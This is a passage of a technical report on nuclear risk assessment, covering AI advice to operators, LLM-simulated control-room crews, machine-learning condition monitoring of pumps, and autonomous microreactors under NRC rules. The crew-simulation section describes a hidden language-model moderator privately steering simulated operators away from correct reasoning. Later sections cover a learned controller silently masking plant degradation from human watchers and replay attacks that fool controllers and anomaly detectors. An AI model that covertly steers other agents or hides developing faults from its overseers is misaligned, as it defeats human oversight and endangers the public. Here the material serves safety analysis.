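The estimate of mental error can take up to 150 seconds, or five steps in a simulation like Acosta and Siu's. In a fast accident, the assistant might therefore set its limits for a situation that has already changed. The estimate also comes from a language model. An analyst modeling *NuHF-Claw* would need to include an event in which the risk estimate is too low, and shouldn't assume that this event is independent of an error in the advice.

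Xiao and colleagues tested the system on a full-scope simulator of a gas-cooled reactor, with graduate students carrying out a shutdown. The paper lists three participants in one place and six in another. Each worked for 20 to 40 minutes and together they produced about three hours of data, which fits six better. The researchers report that the predicted times closely matched the students' recorded cursor movements and that the workload predictions agreed with questionnaires. These results support the predictions of time and workload, but they can't validate an HEP because the students used a checking card that eliminated skipped steps. The researchers did not compare operators with and without the assistant, and they leave tests with working control-room crews to future work.

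*NuHF-Claw* uses a lognormal distribution with σ = 0.28, following NRC guidance. With that value in the timing example, the probability of finishing too late is 3.4 percent without the tool and 1.8 percent with it, so the tool prevents less than half of the failures. The break-even error rate falls from 23 percent to about 10 percent.

*TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gave three copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 the roles of supervisor, coordinator and operator. The simulation replayed Three Mile Island in 15 rounds of about 10 minutes and Chernobyl in 12 rounds of about 2 minutes. In each round, the program gave the models new plant events, which they discussed in order of rank. Afterward, another language model scored the full conversation on measures such as how long the crew took to reach the right diagnosis and how often it suppressed dissent.

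| Result | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 30 | 20 |
| Runs with usable scores | 23 | 19 |
| Runs that met all the historical criteria | 10 (43.5%) | 10 (52.6%) |
| Time to the right diagnosis in those runs | 134.8 minutes on average (138 in the real accident) | Never reached, as in the real accident |

The match of 134.8 to 138 minutes is less impressive than it looks because a hidden moderator, also a language model, checked each round for behavior that departed from the historical record and sent private corrections to the simulated operators. In the Three Mile Island simulation, many of these corrections stopped the operators from reaching the right diagnosis too soon, and the ones that held back better reasoning were concentrated in rounds 9 to 12. The operators then reached the right diagnosis after 130 to 140 minutes in every usable run, around round 13 or 14.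 Xiao and colleagues confirm that without the moderator the models would have corrected their diagnosis faster than the real crew did.

Because of that tendency, an analyst who used unsupervised language models to simulate a crew would probably underestimate how long real operators hold on to a mistaken diagnosis. Using the moderator, however, requires the analyst to know the crew's behavior in advance, and nobody knows how a crew will behave in a future accident.

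*TEAM-SimHRA* also lacks the feedback of a dynamic PRA, because plant events follow the historical timeline whatever the simulated crew decides. And since every run starts from an accident that really happened, the share of runs that fail is not an HEP. Suppression of dissent scored 100 percent in every usable run, so that score can't distinguish better crews from worse ones. The score for incorrect use of procedures ranged from 0 to 100 percent and accounted for every failure to meet the historical criteria. The researchers attribute this instability to the scoring model and suggest adding fixed rules.

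### Calibration and new cases

For HUNTER, Boring and colleagues recommend calibrating the virtual operator on one scenario, such as a loss of feedwater, and then predicting another, such as startup, without using human data from the second scenario. If the prediction matches that data, they consider the model reasonably validated and ready for untested scenarios. This is a much better test than checking a model against the data used to build it, but it covers only the parts of the model that the second scenario uses. A match on startup would provide little evidence about how operators respond to wrong advice if neither scenario contained any.

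Coyne followed a similar sequence with ADS-IDAC, calibrating it with data from Halden crews and predicting how crews would handle two versions of a loss of feedwater. After comparing the predictions with what the crews did, Coyne adjusted the model and compared it with the same experiments again. The adjustments may well have improved the model, but only the first comparison tested its ability to predict.

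The human data also have limits. INL researchers timed 20 students and 20 professional operators on five types of small task in Rancor and tested how well 13 statistical distributions fitted the times. The lognormal distribution passed the test of fit in only four of the ten combinations of task and group. None of the 13 fitted the time either group took to check an indicator. The total time for a response made up of many small tasks may follow a different pattern, but analysts should not assume a lognormal distribution without checking.

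Its spread is also hard to measure. If researchers time 20 crews and estimate σ at 0.4, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.30 to 0.58. In the timing example, the unaided probability of finishing too late could then be anywhere from 5 to 19 percent, even if the median is exactly right, and more simulation runs would not narrow that range.

Existing experiments may provide better data on automation. To update IDHEAS-ECA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked INL to re-examine earlier studies for the effects of automation, self-checking and peer-checking on human reliability in fully digital control rooms. Data are missing on crews that use AI advice. Experiments with unaided crews could support the 12-minute median in the example, but not the 8 minutes with correct advice or the 18 minutes with wrong advice.

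An analyst can sometimes reach a decision without all of them. Even if every crew that received wrong advice finished too late, the tool in the 20-minute example would still lower the probability of lateness from 10 to about 6 percent. This conclusion depends on the tool being right 95 percent of the time in that accident and on correct advice saving about four minutes, but not on the 18-minute figure. Researchers who can run only a few experiments should therefore start by measuring how often the tool is right and how much time correct advice saves.

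## Using machine-learning condition monitoring to set component failure data

A PRA needs failure probabilities for pumps, valves and generators as well as for crews. Condition monitoring can change the equipment probabilities. A machine-learning monitor might detect a worn bearing weeks before the pump seizes, or detect within a day that a standby pump would not start. The analyst must then decide which number in the PRA to revise. Revising the wrong one, or crediting the same benefit twice, makes the plant look safer than it is.

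### Where failure rates and unavailabilities come from

The simplest estimate of a failure rate is the number of failures divided by the hours of service. One plant rarely has enough failures for this, so analysts start from records pooled across many plants. Idaho National Laboratory maintains a system for the NRC that codes operating experience and uses it to update component reliabilities, common-cause parameters and the frequencies of initiating events.

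A Bayesian update then combines the pooled estimate with the plant's own record. If the pooled data carry as much weight as α failures in β hours, and the plant has seen x failures in t hours, the updated mean rate is

λ = (α + x) / (β + t).

Suppose the pooled failure rate for a type of standby pump is 10 per million hours, weighted as if it came from half a failure in 50,000 hours. A plant with four such pumps collects 150,000 pump-hours in a little over four years. If it has had one failure in that time, the updated rate is 1.5 / 200,000, or 7.5 per million hours. If it has had none, the rate is 2.5 per million hours. The pooled data keep the estimate from falling to zero after a few years without a failure.

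For a standby component, the PRA also needs the unavailability, the fraction of time in which the component could not do its job. A standby pump can fail silently and stay failed until someone tests it. If technicians test it every T hours, a failure stays hidden for T/2 hours on average, so the unavailability is about

U = λT / 2.

This leaves out time spent on tests and repairs, as well as failures caused by the stress of starting, which PRAs usually model as a probability per demand.

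Monitoring can affect these numbers in three ways. If it leads technicians to repair a worn pump before the pump fails, λ falls. If it reveals a failure that has already happened, λ is unchanged but the failure stays hidden for less time. If the plant relies on monitoring to justify testing less often, T rises, which by itself increases the risk.

### A standby pump with fewer tests

Take a pump with a failure rate of 0.00001 per hour and quarterly tests, 2,190 hours apart. Its unavailability is 0.00001 × 2,190 / 2, or about 0.011. Now suppose that a monitor reveals a share c of failures within d hours, and that the others wait for the next test:

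U = cλd + (1 − c)λT / 2.

| Tests | Failures revealed within 24 hours | Unavailability |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | None | 0.011 |
| Quarterly | 80% | 0.0024 |
| Yearly | 80% | 0.0090 |
| Yearly | None | 0.044 |

The monitor cuts the unavailability by more than three quarters if the plant keeps its quarterly tests. If the plant tests yearly instead, it loses most of that reduction, and the 20 percent of failures that the monitor misses cause nearly all the remaining unavailability.

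The yearly schedule is no worse than the old one if c is at least

c = (T₂ − T₁) / (T₂ − 2d) = (8,760 − 2,190) / (8,760 − 48) ≈ 0.75,

where T₁ is the old test interval and T₂ the new one. The failure rate cancels out, so a very reliable pump needs the same coverage as a poor one. Stretching the interval to two years raises the break-even coverage to 88 percent. Tests have costs too. If each one takes the pump out of service for four hours, going from quarterly to yearly saves 12 hours a year, and the break-even coverage falls to about 72 percent.

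Coverage is hard to measure because it requires failures, which are rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor catches at least 75 percent of them, it would have to catch 11 out of 11, which would take about 126 pump-years at this failure rate. If it caught 8 out of 10, the 95 percent confidence interval for coverage would run from 44 to 97 percent, and the unavailability with yearly tests could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.024. Deliberately damaging pumps on a test rig would provide failures faster, but they may not resemble the ones that occur in the plant. Longer test intervals also slow the measurement, since a failure the monitor misses usually stays hidden until the next test.

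Many monitors also work poorly on a standby pump. A stationary pump has no flow and no vibration of its own, so it provides little usable data for a model trained on running pumps. Oil level, winding insulation and the state of the power supply are still measurable, but a seized shaft may show up only when someone tries to turn it. If the monitor itself is out of order without anyone noticing more than about 6 percent of the time, a coverage of 80 percent drops below the break-even point.

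### False alarms and shared blind spots

In the yearly schedule with 80 percent coverage, the pump is unavailable for about 17.5 fewer hours a year than with quarterly tests alone. One false alarm a year that takes the pump out of service for 18 hours cancels this benefit. Matrachisia, Scarbrough and colleagues warn in *Regulatory Implications of Advanced Technologies for Component Condition Monitoring* that nuisance alarms could also make staff less attentive. The detector in the NRC's recirculation pump study would raise such alarms in any normal condition it had not learned.

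Plants usually have two or more standby pumps for the same job, and one algorithm may monitor them all. Suppose the monitor works perfectly in four years out of five but detects nothing in the fifth, perhaps after a bad software update. The average for a single pump is the same as with 80 percent coverage, but the average for a pair is different because both pumps go unmonitored in the same year. The next table treats the pumps' failures as independent and their test times as unrelated.

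| Arrangement for two pumps | One pump unavailable | Both unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly tests, no monitor | 0.011 | 0.00012 |
| Yearly tests, separate monitors that go blind independently | 0.0090 | 0.00008 |
| Yearly tests, one shared monitor | 0.0090 | 0.00038 |

The shared monitor lowers each pump's unavailability but triples the probability that both pumps are unavailable at once. An analyst who enters a new unavailability for each pump and lets the software multiply them would miss this increase.

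Common-cause failures need their own coverage estimate, because a monitor trained on single-pump failures might not detect a bad batch of oil that makes both pumps drift together, especially if it compares one pump with the other. If 5 percent of failures disable both pumps at once, these failures alone contribute an unavailability of about 0.00055 with quarterly tests. With yearly tests and no coverage of these failures, that contribution rises to 0.0022.

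### How monitoring distorts the failure record

The Bayesian update assumes that the plant counts failures the same way as the pooled database. A monitor makes that harder.

A pump that triggers an alarm for a worn bearing may still be able to start and run for the 24 hours that the PRA requires, so an alarm alone does not count as a failure. If the plant in the earlier example counted four such alarms as well as its one real failure, the updated rate would be 27.5 per million hours instead of 7.5. Installing a sensitive monitor would then make a plant's pumps look much less reliable than they are.

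Early repairs cause the reverse error. If technicians fix every pump that the monitor flags, the record may show no failures, and the estimated rate drops to 2.5 per million hours. That can be a fair estimate for pumps under this monitor and repair policy, but it is weak evidence of how fast they wear out, and it stops being valid if the monitor is removed. An analyst who uses the lower rate and also credits the monitor with preventing the same failures counts the monitor's benefit twice. It is safer to record separately which repairs prevented a likely failure and which failures the monitor revealed after they occurred.

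The analyst can also count the plant's history twice. Its failures may already be in the pooled data, or the developer may have trained the monitor on the same maintenance records that the analyst later uses for the update. Counting the same 150,000 failure-free hours twice lowers the estimated failure rate from 2.5 to 1.4 per million hours without any new evidence.

### Idaho's in-service testing case

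US rules already prescribe most of the tests that monitoring might replace. The NRC requires plants to follow a code from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring* (Godbole, Chen and colleagues, July 2025), a report for the NRC, summarizes the code. Technicians must test each pump in the testing program every three months, for at least two minutes, under conditions as stable as the system allows. For example, they might adjust the flow until the pressure difference across the pump is near its reference value, then compare the measured flow with the reference flow. A pump that runs more often than once every three months needs no separate test if the plant can show that the pump ran at reference conditions and that staff assessed the required measurements.

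The code allows some monitoring. Code Case OMN-29 sets out alternative rules for a pump condition monitoring program. Under separate, non-mandatory ASME guidance, the plant identifies the faults a program could detect and their symptoms, chooses suitable analysis methods, and sets criteria for evaluating the pump. Matrachisia and colleagues describe another code, OM-2, that ASME was preparing in 2024 for new and advanced reactors. It would allow condition monitoring where the plant justifies it and the NRC approves. In slides from May 2026, NRC staff propose matching their scrutiny to the component's importance to risk, the monitor's function, the consequences if it fails, and the maturity of the technology.

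For example, Godbole and colleagues built a monitor for leaks in a reactor coolant pump's thermal barrier, a heat exchanger that shields the pump's bearing from hot reactor water. They had no suitable experimental data, so they ran nine simulations, covering three power levels at each of three points in the fuel cycle. In each simulation, the leak grew in steps from zero to 50 gallons per minute. A neural network then estimated the size of the leak from 53 variables.

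For leaks of up to 5 gallons per minute, the average error was about 0.02 gallons per minute. The simulator's alarm sounds only above 50 gallons per minute, so a monitor this accurate could give warning long before the alarm does. Ordinary linear regression had an average error of 0.07 to 0.09 gallons per minute, which would also be accurate enough to catch a leak of one gallon per minute.

However, the accuracy is a doubtful guide to performance in a real plant. One of the 53 inputs was a simulator flag corresponding to this very leak, which a plant would not have. When the researchers examined which inputs drove individual predictions, the flag was repeatedly among the strongest. The monitor might work well on real sensors alone, including cooling-water flow, which was another strong input, but Godbole and colleagues do not report a version without the flag. The test data also came from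 the same nine runs as the training data, so the network was never tested on a leak that developed differently.

Even a perfect leak estimate would not replace the quarterly test of a standby pump, because the test reveals any fault that stops the pump from starting or delivering water, while the monitor covers only one fault in a pump that runs continuously. Godbole and colleagues do not derive a failure rate, coverage or a change in a PRA. To argue for a longer test interval, a plant would need a list of the failures the test reveals and an estimate of how many the monitor would detect.

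US plants can make such arguments through a surveillance frequency control program, which keeps the testing requirements but lets a plant change how often it tests by following a risk-informed procedure. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Use Cases for Risk Informed System Health and Asset Management* (2024) covers the use of machine learning to support evaluating these changes, and the effect of different test frequencies on the PRA.

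### Enhanced risk monitors

Many plants use a risk monitor, software that recalculates the PRA when equipment status changes, such as when a pump is out for maintenance. The software treats each component as either available or unavailable, so a pump with a failing bearing counts the same as a healthy one until someone switches it off. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory proposed an "enhanced risk monitor" that would replace fixed failure rates with predictions based on each component's condition.

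Ramuhalli, Hirt and colleagues (2015) tried the idea in *Prototypic Enhanced Risk Monitor Framework and Evaluation*, on a simplified PRA of a plant with two liquid-metal reactors. The core damage frequency began at 0.42 per million years, against an assumed limit of 1. With aging rates taken from the general population of pumps, it crossed the limit in year 12. With invented condition measurements, one coolant pump's deterioration was noticeable by year 12, but the frequency was not predicted to cross the limit until year 37. A second pump then began to age, and the predicted date moved up to year 29. Replacing only the first pump in year 28 lowered the frequency to 0.68 per million years.

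Condition monitoring looks useful in this comparison partly because the researchers assumed that most of the other pumps aged 200 times more slowly in the monitored case than in the population case. If real measurements had shown faster aging, the monitor would have indicated earlier replacements. That might still have been the right decision, but it would not have produced the same savings.

*Summary Describing Integration of ERM Methodology into Supervisory Control Framework* (Ramuhalli, Hirt and colleagues, 2016) describes a later set of cases that shows more clearly where the benefit comes from. One pump's failure rate stays constant for nine years and then grows as (t/9)^3.5, reaching 185 times its original value by year 40. The table gives the core damage frequency averaged over the plant's life.

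| Pump's condition and maintenance | Core damage frequency, per million years |
|---|---|
| No significant aging | 0.419 |
| Aging, no maintenance | 0.807 |
| Aging, maintenance every 6 years | 0.495 |
| Faster aging from year 20, still every 6 years | 0.586 |
| Faster aging from year 20, changed to every 4 years | 0.548 |
| Slower aging from year 20, still every 6 years | 0.424 |
| Slower aging from year 20, changed to every 8 years | 0.427 |

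Most of the improvement, from 0.807 to 0.495, comes from routine six-year maintenance, which needs no monitor. In year 20, the monitor detects that the pump is aging faster than expected, and adjusting the maintenance schedule in response lowers the average from 0.586 to 0.548, or about 6 percent. The average understates the benefit somewhat, because without the change the frequency would exceed the limit after year 38. When the pump turned out to be aging slowly, relaxing the schedule slightly raised both the risk and the researchers' cost index.

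Ramuhalli and colleagues also tested whether errors in the predicted aging curve would matter. Across five differently shaped curves, the average core damage frequency without maintenance varied only from 0.413 to 0.418, and they concluded that small prediction errors were unlikely to change the choice of maintenance strategy. But in the formula for this test, the pump's failure rate starts near zero and reaches its ordinary value only in year 40. The test could hardly have shown a large effect, because none of the curves made the pump less reliable than a new pump in the other cases.

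All these figures depend on assumed aging curves. The 2015 report assumes a function that converts condition measurements into a failure rate, and it omits uncertainty bounds from its results for simplicity. Ramuhalli and colleagues call it debatable whether the method would be worth its cost if those bounds were wide. They also looked for failure data from earlier reactors to use in the model but found little.

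### From a health score to a failure probability

There is a good argument for estimating failure rates separately for each component. A pooled rate averages over good and bad pumps, but a pump that vibrates more each month is more likely to fail than the average one. Yadav, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Assessment of Dynamic PRA Techniques with Industry-Average Component Performance Data*, criticize current risk monitors for not properly accounting for unit-specific deterioration. Kim, Kim and Heo (2018) note in *Failure rate updates using condition-based prognostics in probabilistic safety assessments* that conventional PRAs usually leave out aging because plants manage it in separate programs. Component-specific estimates help new reactor types most, because these have little operating history to pool.

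The difficulty is converting a measurement into a probability. An Idaho method in *Dynamic PRA with Component Aging and Degradation* (2017) uses vibration readings from a deteriorating pump to update its failure rate over time. A common model of this general kind is

λ(x) = λ₀ × e^(bx),

where x is the rise in vibration and b sets how strongly it affects the failure rate. If b is 0.5, one unit of extra vibration raises the rate by a factor of 1.6, and if b is 2, by a factor of 7.4. To estimate b, someone has to let pumps with high vibration keep running and record when they fail. Nuclear plants repair them instead, so the data that would settle the question hardly accumulate.

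Mandelli, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), also at Idaho, avoid the conversion. In *Integration of Condition-Based, Diagnostic, Prognostic, And Anomaly Detection Data into Reliability Models*, they argue that a component's health should depend only on its own data, not on an industry average adjusted by Bayesian updating. They give each component a margin M between 1 (perfectly healthy) and 0 (failed), and combine the margins in an ordinary fault tree using new rules. If the failure of either of two components disables the system, the system's margin is the smaller of their margins. If both must fail to disable it, one option is √(M_A² + M_B²). Two pumps with margins of 0.3 would have a joint margin of 0.42 if either pump is enough, and 0.3 if the system needs both.

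A margin may be all an engineer needs to decide which pump to repair first. But an analyst can't use it to calculate a core damage frequency, because multiplying a margin by the number of disturbances per year gives nothing meaningful. Margins for different components may not be comparable either. A motor halfway to its temperature limit and a component whose classifier output is midway between healthy and faulty both score 0.5, but there is no reason to think they are equally likely to fail.

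One of the margin formulas that Mandelli and colleagues propose divides the density of healthy data at the current reading by the sum of the healthy and faulty densities. By Bayes' rule, this margin equals the probability that the component is healthy if half of all such components are faulty. Under that assumption, a pump with a margin of 0.1 has a 90 percent probability of being faulty, because the faulty density is nine times the healthy density. If only 1 percent of pumps are faulty at any time, the odds of a fault are 9 × 0.01 / 0.99, which gives a probability of about 8 percent.

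The obvious source for the 1 percent is the pooled industry record that Mandelli and colleagues want to move away from. It is therefore better to combine the industry's data with the component's own, starting from the pooled rate and updating it with the health score. Even then, 8 percent is the probability that the pump has a fault now, while the PRA requires the probability that it fails to start or run when needed in an accident. These probabilities differ because a pump with a worn bearing may run for months.

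Until someone measures that link, an analyst can assume the worst case, as with a novelty detector's miss rate. Ramuhalli and colleagues describe an importance measure that treats the suspect component as failed and compares the resulting core damage frequency with the target. If the frequency is still below the target, the plant can keep running while technicians plan the repair.

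## Modeling autonomous microreactors with few or remote operators

Microreactor designers want to show that a reactor stays safe with nobody in the control room. Software could then run it from day to day while one crew monitors several reactors remotely.

Microreactors range from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts, and their small output makes a normal crew very expensive per megawatt-hour. NRC rules for a single operating power reactor require at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave and training, so four posts take 20. At a hypothetical $150,000 per person, that comes to $3 million a year. Operators would then cost about 40 cents per megawatt-hour at a 1,000-megawatt plant, but about $190 at a 2-megawatt microreactor. If one post at a remote center covered ten such microreactors,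 the cost would fall to about $5 per megawatt-hour.

The technical case for fewer operators rests on passive safety, which means that the reactor stays cool without pumps or human action. An hour after shutdown, a reactor still produces roughly 1 percent of its earlier heat. That is 30 megawatts for a large reactor that ran at 3,000 megawatts of heat, but only 100 kilowatts for a microreactor that ran at 10 megawatts. A small core may be able to lose 100 kilowatts through its walls. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), a proposed rule known as Part 57, would require passive heat removal and a core whose power falls as its temperature rises.

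Operators of an autonomous microreactor would still restart it after a trip, arrange maintenance, alert the emergency services and deal with anything the designers had not foreseen, but they would not have to start a cooling system within 20 minutes.

### Levels of autonomy

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 defines five "notional" levels of AI and autonomy. The last column below adds what each level would usually mean for a PRA.

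| Level | Role of the AI | What the analyst models |
|---|---|---|
| 0: not used | None | Operator actions as before |
| 1: insight | Assists with work that does not affect plant safety or control | Usually nothing |
| 2: collaboration | Makes recommendations that a person checks and carries out | An HEP that allows for right and wrong advice |
| 3: operation | Decides and acts under human oversight | Controller failure, plus an HEP for taking over |
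| 4: fully autonomous | Operates and adapts without relying on people | Controller failure, with no human recovery |

One reactor can be at several levels at once. Its software might adjust power at level 4 but only recommend when to restart after a trip, which is level 2. The analyst therefore has to assign a level to each task.

The plan also distinguishes autonomy from automation. An automatic shutdown system acts when a reading crosses a limit that engineers have set, whereas an autonomous system learns from data when to act and what to do. Part 57 would instead describe autonomous operation as performing operating and safety functions without human intervention, external commands or input from an active control system. Read literally, that description covers a reactor that cools itself without software and excludes one whose neural network moves the control rods.

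### Learned controllers in the laboratory

North Carolina State University led the development of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control (NAMAC) system for advanced reactors. The system combines simulations, plant data and AI to produce operating procedures in real time. *Development of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control (NAMAC) System* explains that it gives recommendations to operators, so it belongs at level 2 despite its name.

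NAMAC has three layers, according to slides from the American Nuclear Society. A knowledge base stores simulations, operating data and procedures. A development layer uses these to build digital twins, including one that diagnoses the plant's condition and one that predicts what will happen next. The third layer assembles the accepted twins into a workflow that supports decisions. The developers refined NAMAC on a simulator of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, aiming for reasonable recommendations during complex losses of coolant flow.

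An analyst should not treat the diagnostic and predictive digital twins as independent checks. If the diagnostic twin estimates the coolant flow incorrectly, the predictive twin starts from the wrong state and may predict that a harmful action is safe. Both twins may also omit any accident that is missing from the knowledge base.

Researchers at the University of New Mexico have gone further toward direct control. Their microreactor design, VSLLIM, would produce 1 megawatt of heat for 92 years at full power, or 10 megawatts for 5.6 years. *Remote Control and Autonomous Operation of the Very-Small, Long-Life, Modular (VSLLIM) Microreactor*, by El-Genk, Schriener and Shaheen, describes a neural network that positions the control rods in a digital twin of the reactor. The team trained the network by reinforcement learning, a method that developers have also applied to chemical plants. *Testing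 and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture* (2026) reports the team's tests of remote and autonomous control on the twin, completed by January 2026.

Such tests can't reveal errors in the twin, such as a wrong model of how the core responds to a rod movement. For a PRA, the analyst also needs to know how often the controller causes a disturbance. Showing with 95 percent confidence that this happens less than once in ten years takes about 30 reactor-years without such a disturbance, and simulated years count only if they represent real ones.

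Research reactors can provide some of the missing evidence. Chatzidakis (2023) presented plans to train algorithms on data from a VSLLIM model and test them in PUR-1, Purdue University's research reactor, beginning with start-up and power changes. Also in 2023, Idaho National Laboratory and Idaho State University unveiled a digital twin of a 5-watt research reactor. Power Magazine's *Idaho Digital Twin Project Trailblazing for Nuclear* describes the twin as the industry's first in near real time. It predicts the reactor's performance from live data, and Enlit's *First digital twin of a nuclear reactor* mentions remote control only as a future possibility. A 5-watt reactor is well suited to testing sensors, software and communications, but it produces far too little heat to test whether passive cooling would cope with a controller's mistake.

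### Accidents that begin with the controller

Besides causing extra trips, a controller can start an accident from a worse condition than the PRA assumes. For example, it can withdraw a control rod too far and heat the core before the automatic shutdown acts.

In an example with invented numbers, a reactor has one ordinary trip a year, after which passive cooling fails with a probability of 1 in a million. Once in ten years, the controller overheats the core before a trip, and passive cooling then fails with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The frequency of failed cooling is

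1 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 11 in a million per year.

An analyst who only raised the number of ordinary trips from 1 to 1.1 a year would get 1.1 in a million. Disturbances caused by the controller need their own event tree because they leave the passive system with less margin.

A controller can reduce that margin without causing a trip. If a heat exchanger slowly clogs, the controller may keep the temperature normal by opening a valve a little further each week. By the time the valve reaches its limit and the accident begins, the exchanger is already badly clogged, and anyone watching only the temperature has had no warning.

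### The lost recovery

Designers may remove an operator action from the plant because the reactor no longer needs it. They also remove the chance that the person doing that job would notice something else and correct it. For a controller fault followed by a failed automatic shutdown, the frequency is

f = λ × P(automatic shutdown fails) × P(operator fails to recover).

Suppose the controller causes 0.1 disturbances a year, the automatic shutdown fails once in 10,000 demands, and the operator fails to shut the reactor down by hand 5 percent of the time. The frequency of disturbances in which the reactor is not shut down is then 0.5 in a million per year. Without the operator, the last factor becomes 1 and the frequency rises to 10 in a million per year.

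Operators also cause disturbances, which a plant without operators would avoid. If operators missed only 5 percent of their own mistakes, the same share as for the controller's, they would have to cause more than 1.9 disturbances a year for the plant to be safer without them. But people often fail to see their own errors. If operators missed 20 percent of them, the break-even point would fall to about 0.5 disturbances a year.

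A remote operator can still recover from some failures, but more steps have to succeed. The controller must detect that it can't handle the situation, its alert must reach the center, and someone there must be free, understand the situation and act in time. If each of these five steps fails 2 percent of the time, the handover fails almost 10 percent of the time. The first step may be the least reliable, because a controller that is wrong but detects nothing unusual sends no alert, and a novelty detector may also miss the problem. A simple temperature alarm that bypasses the controller would help.

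The operator's skills may also fade, since the NRC expects that some microreactors may go very long periods without anyone controlling their power manually.

The event that makes remote recovery necessary can also disable communications. Suppose the link to the remote center is down 0.1 percent of the time on average, but 20 percent of the time after a storm that has also cut the grid connection. With the same 5 percent HEP, remote recovery fails about 5 percent of the time using the average link unavailability and 24 percent of the time using the post-storm value. The analyst should use the 24 percent figure in any accident sequence that the storm starts.

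Designers could make the reactor shut down whenever it loses contact with its remote operators. But a link that is down an average of 0.1 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and if that time comes as five-minute interruptions, the reactor would trip about 105 times a year. Waiting ten minutes before shutting down would avoid those trips, provided the reactor can safely run unsupervised for that long.

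### One operator for ten reactors

A remote center may have plenty of staff on an average day and far too few on a bad one. Imagine one operator on duty for ten reactors, each of which calls for attention twice a week. A call takes 30 minutes. The operator is busy for

10 × 2 × 0.5 = 10 hours out of 168,

or about 6 percent of the time. If the calls arrive at random, the average wait is about one minute.

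If a grid disturbance causes all ten reactors to need the operator at once, the last one waits four and a half hours. If each reactor needs a completed response within one hour, the operator can help two of them in time but not the other eight. The HEP for a randomly chosen reactor is therefore at least 0.8, even if the operator makes no mistakes.

| Time within which each reactor needs a completed response | Reactors one operator can serve | Operators needed for ten reactors |
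|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 | 10 |
| 1 hour | 2 | 5 |
| 2 hours | 4 | 3 |
| 5 hours | 10 | 1 |

The minimum size of the remote crew depends on how long passive safety can keep a reactor safe without operator action. A reactor that can go days without intervention adds very little to the crew's workload, while reactors that need a decision within an hour could require one operator for every two reactors.

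Ordinary workload statistics would hardly reveal the problem, because with one such disturbance a year, the ten simultaneous calls would be about 1 percent of the year's total. An analyst who models each reactor separately would also miss it by assuming in each PRA that the operator is free to deal with that reactor. The analyst has to model the operator's availability as a shared event whose probability depends on how many reactors the disturbance affects.

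The center could use software to rank the calls by urgency, so that the operator helps the two most urgent reactors first. The PRA would then need an event for a wrong ranking.

### One fault in every copy

Many mass-produced microreactors will probably run the same controller. In one hypothetical fleet of 100 reactors, each controller has an independent 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. In a second hypothetical fleet of the same size, a shared software fault has a 1 percent chance each year of disabling all 100 controllers. Both fleets average one failed controller a year, and a PRA of any single reactor gives the same result for both. But the chance that ten or more controllers fail in the same year is less than 1 in 10 million in the first fleet and 1 percent in the second.

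Owners can install an update on a few reactors first, though this mainly catches faults that appear often. If a fault appears once in ten reactor-years, a one-month trial on five reactors has only a 4 percent chance of finding it. Once the update is on all 100 reactors, the fault would cause about ten failures in the first year.

A large fleet gathers experience faster. One hundred reactors that run for a year without a controller-caused disturbance give an upper limit of about 0.03 disturbances per reactor-year. A single reactor would need a century to collect the same evidence. However, a software update may make much of that record irrelevant, and the limit doesn't cover a fault that is triggered by a particular date or a rare grid condition and appears in every reactor at once.

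Part 57 could lead to very large fleets. In its cost estimate for the proposal, the NRC assumes 2,235 applicants over 40 years. Later applicants could rely on design decisions that the agency has given what it calls generic finality, so a weakness that reviewers missed the first time could be repeated in many plants. Applicants would have to analyze the hazards that reactors at one site pose to one another, as well as any equipment they share. Reactors at different sites can still depend on each other if they use the same software or remote center.

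A cyberattack could also affect the same fleet. Chatzidakis lists attacks that researchers could test, including a replay attack combined with oscillations in the plant and a denial of service as a distraction. In a replay attack, the intruder feeds the control system recordings of normal readings while the real plant changes. The recordings could mislead both the controller and the remote operator at once. They might also get past a novelty detector, because they look just like the data it was trained on.

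Past attacks are a poor guide to how often this would happen, since an attacker can choose the moment and adapt to the defenses. The analyst can instead assume the attack succeeds and see which barriers remain. If an attacker can send false readings to the controller but can't alter a hard-wired temperature trip, the analyst can still credit the trip. The consequence-based cybersecurity program that Part 57 would require seems compatible with this approach. An article in Nuclear Engineering International argues for thorough cybersecurity testing of AI systems whether or not they have a safety role, which makes sense if an ordinary power controller can start an accident.

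### Staffing rules in late 2026

The older US licensing rules, Parts 50 and 52, assume large plants with many people on site, as Orrick's *NRC Proposes New Framework to Enable High-Volume Microreactor Deployment* (2026) notes. They require a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor is running, in addition to the minimum crew on each shift. A microreactor company that wants a smaller staff under these rules must request and justify an exemption.

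Part 53, a newer framework for all reactor technologies, took effect on April 29, 2026. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, it creates a category of "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", whose designs meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident. These plants can use generally licensed operators, who work under one license for a whole class of people instead of individual licenses. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* says that Part 53 also contemplates smaller crews and remote operation.

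Part 57 would go further for small, simple reactors. The NRC would replace the fixed crew numbers with a staffing plan that each applicant supports with human factors analysis. It would divide plants into operator-dependent facilities, which need human action to keep the accident dose within a limit, and operator-independent ones, which don't. Only operator-dependent facilities would need individually licensed operators. Companies running operator-independent facilities would train and examine their own operators under NRC oversight, and those operators would not need the medical examinations required of individually licensed operators. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator could oversee a fleet.

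Even an operator-independent plant would have to let its operators shut the reactor down immediately. They could also depart from the license conditions in an emergency, because the NRC acknowledges that it can't predict every situation. An analyst could therefore include manual shutdown in the PRA of such a plant, with an HEP that reflects the remote link and the operator's lack of practice.

Applicants would have to describe the design features that enable any remote or autonomous operation. Industry representatives have told the NRC that each reactor's design will determine which functions a person needs to carry out or monitor. The agency has not decided how to review such plans. In its proposal, it calls remote and autonomous operation a "paradigm shift" and asks the public whether to allow it at low-consequence plants and what further requirements it would need.

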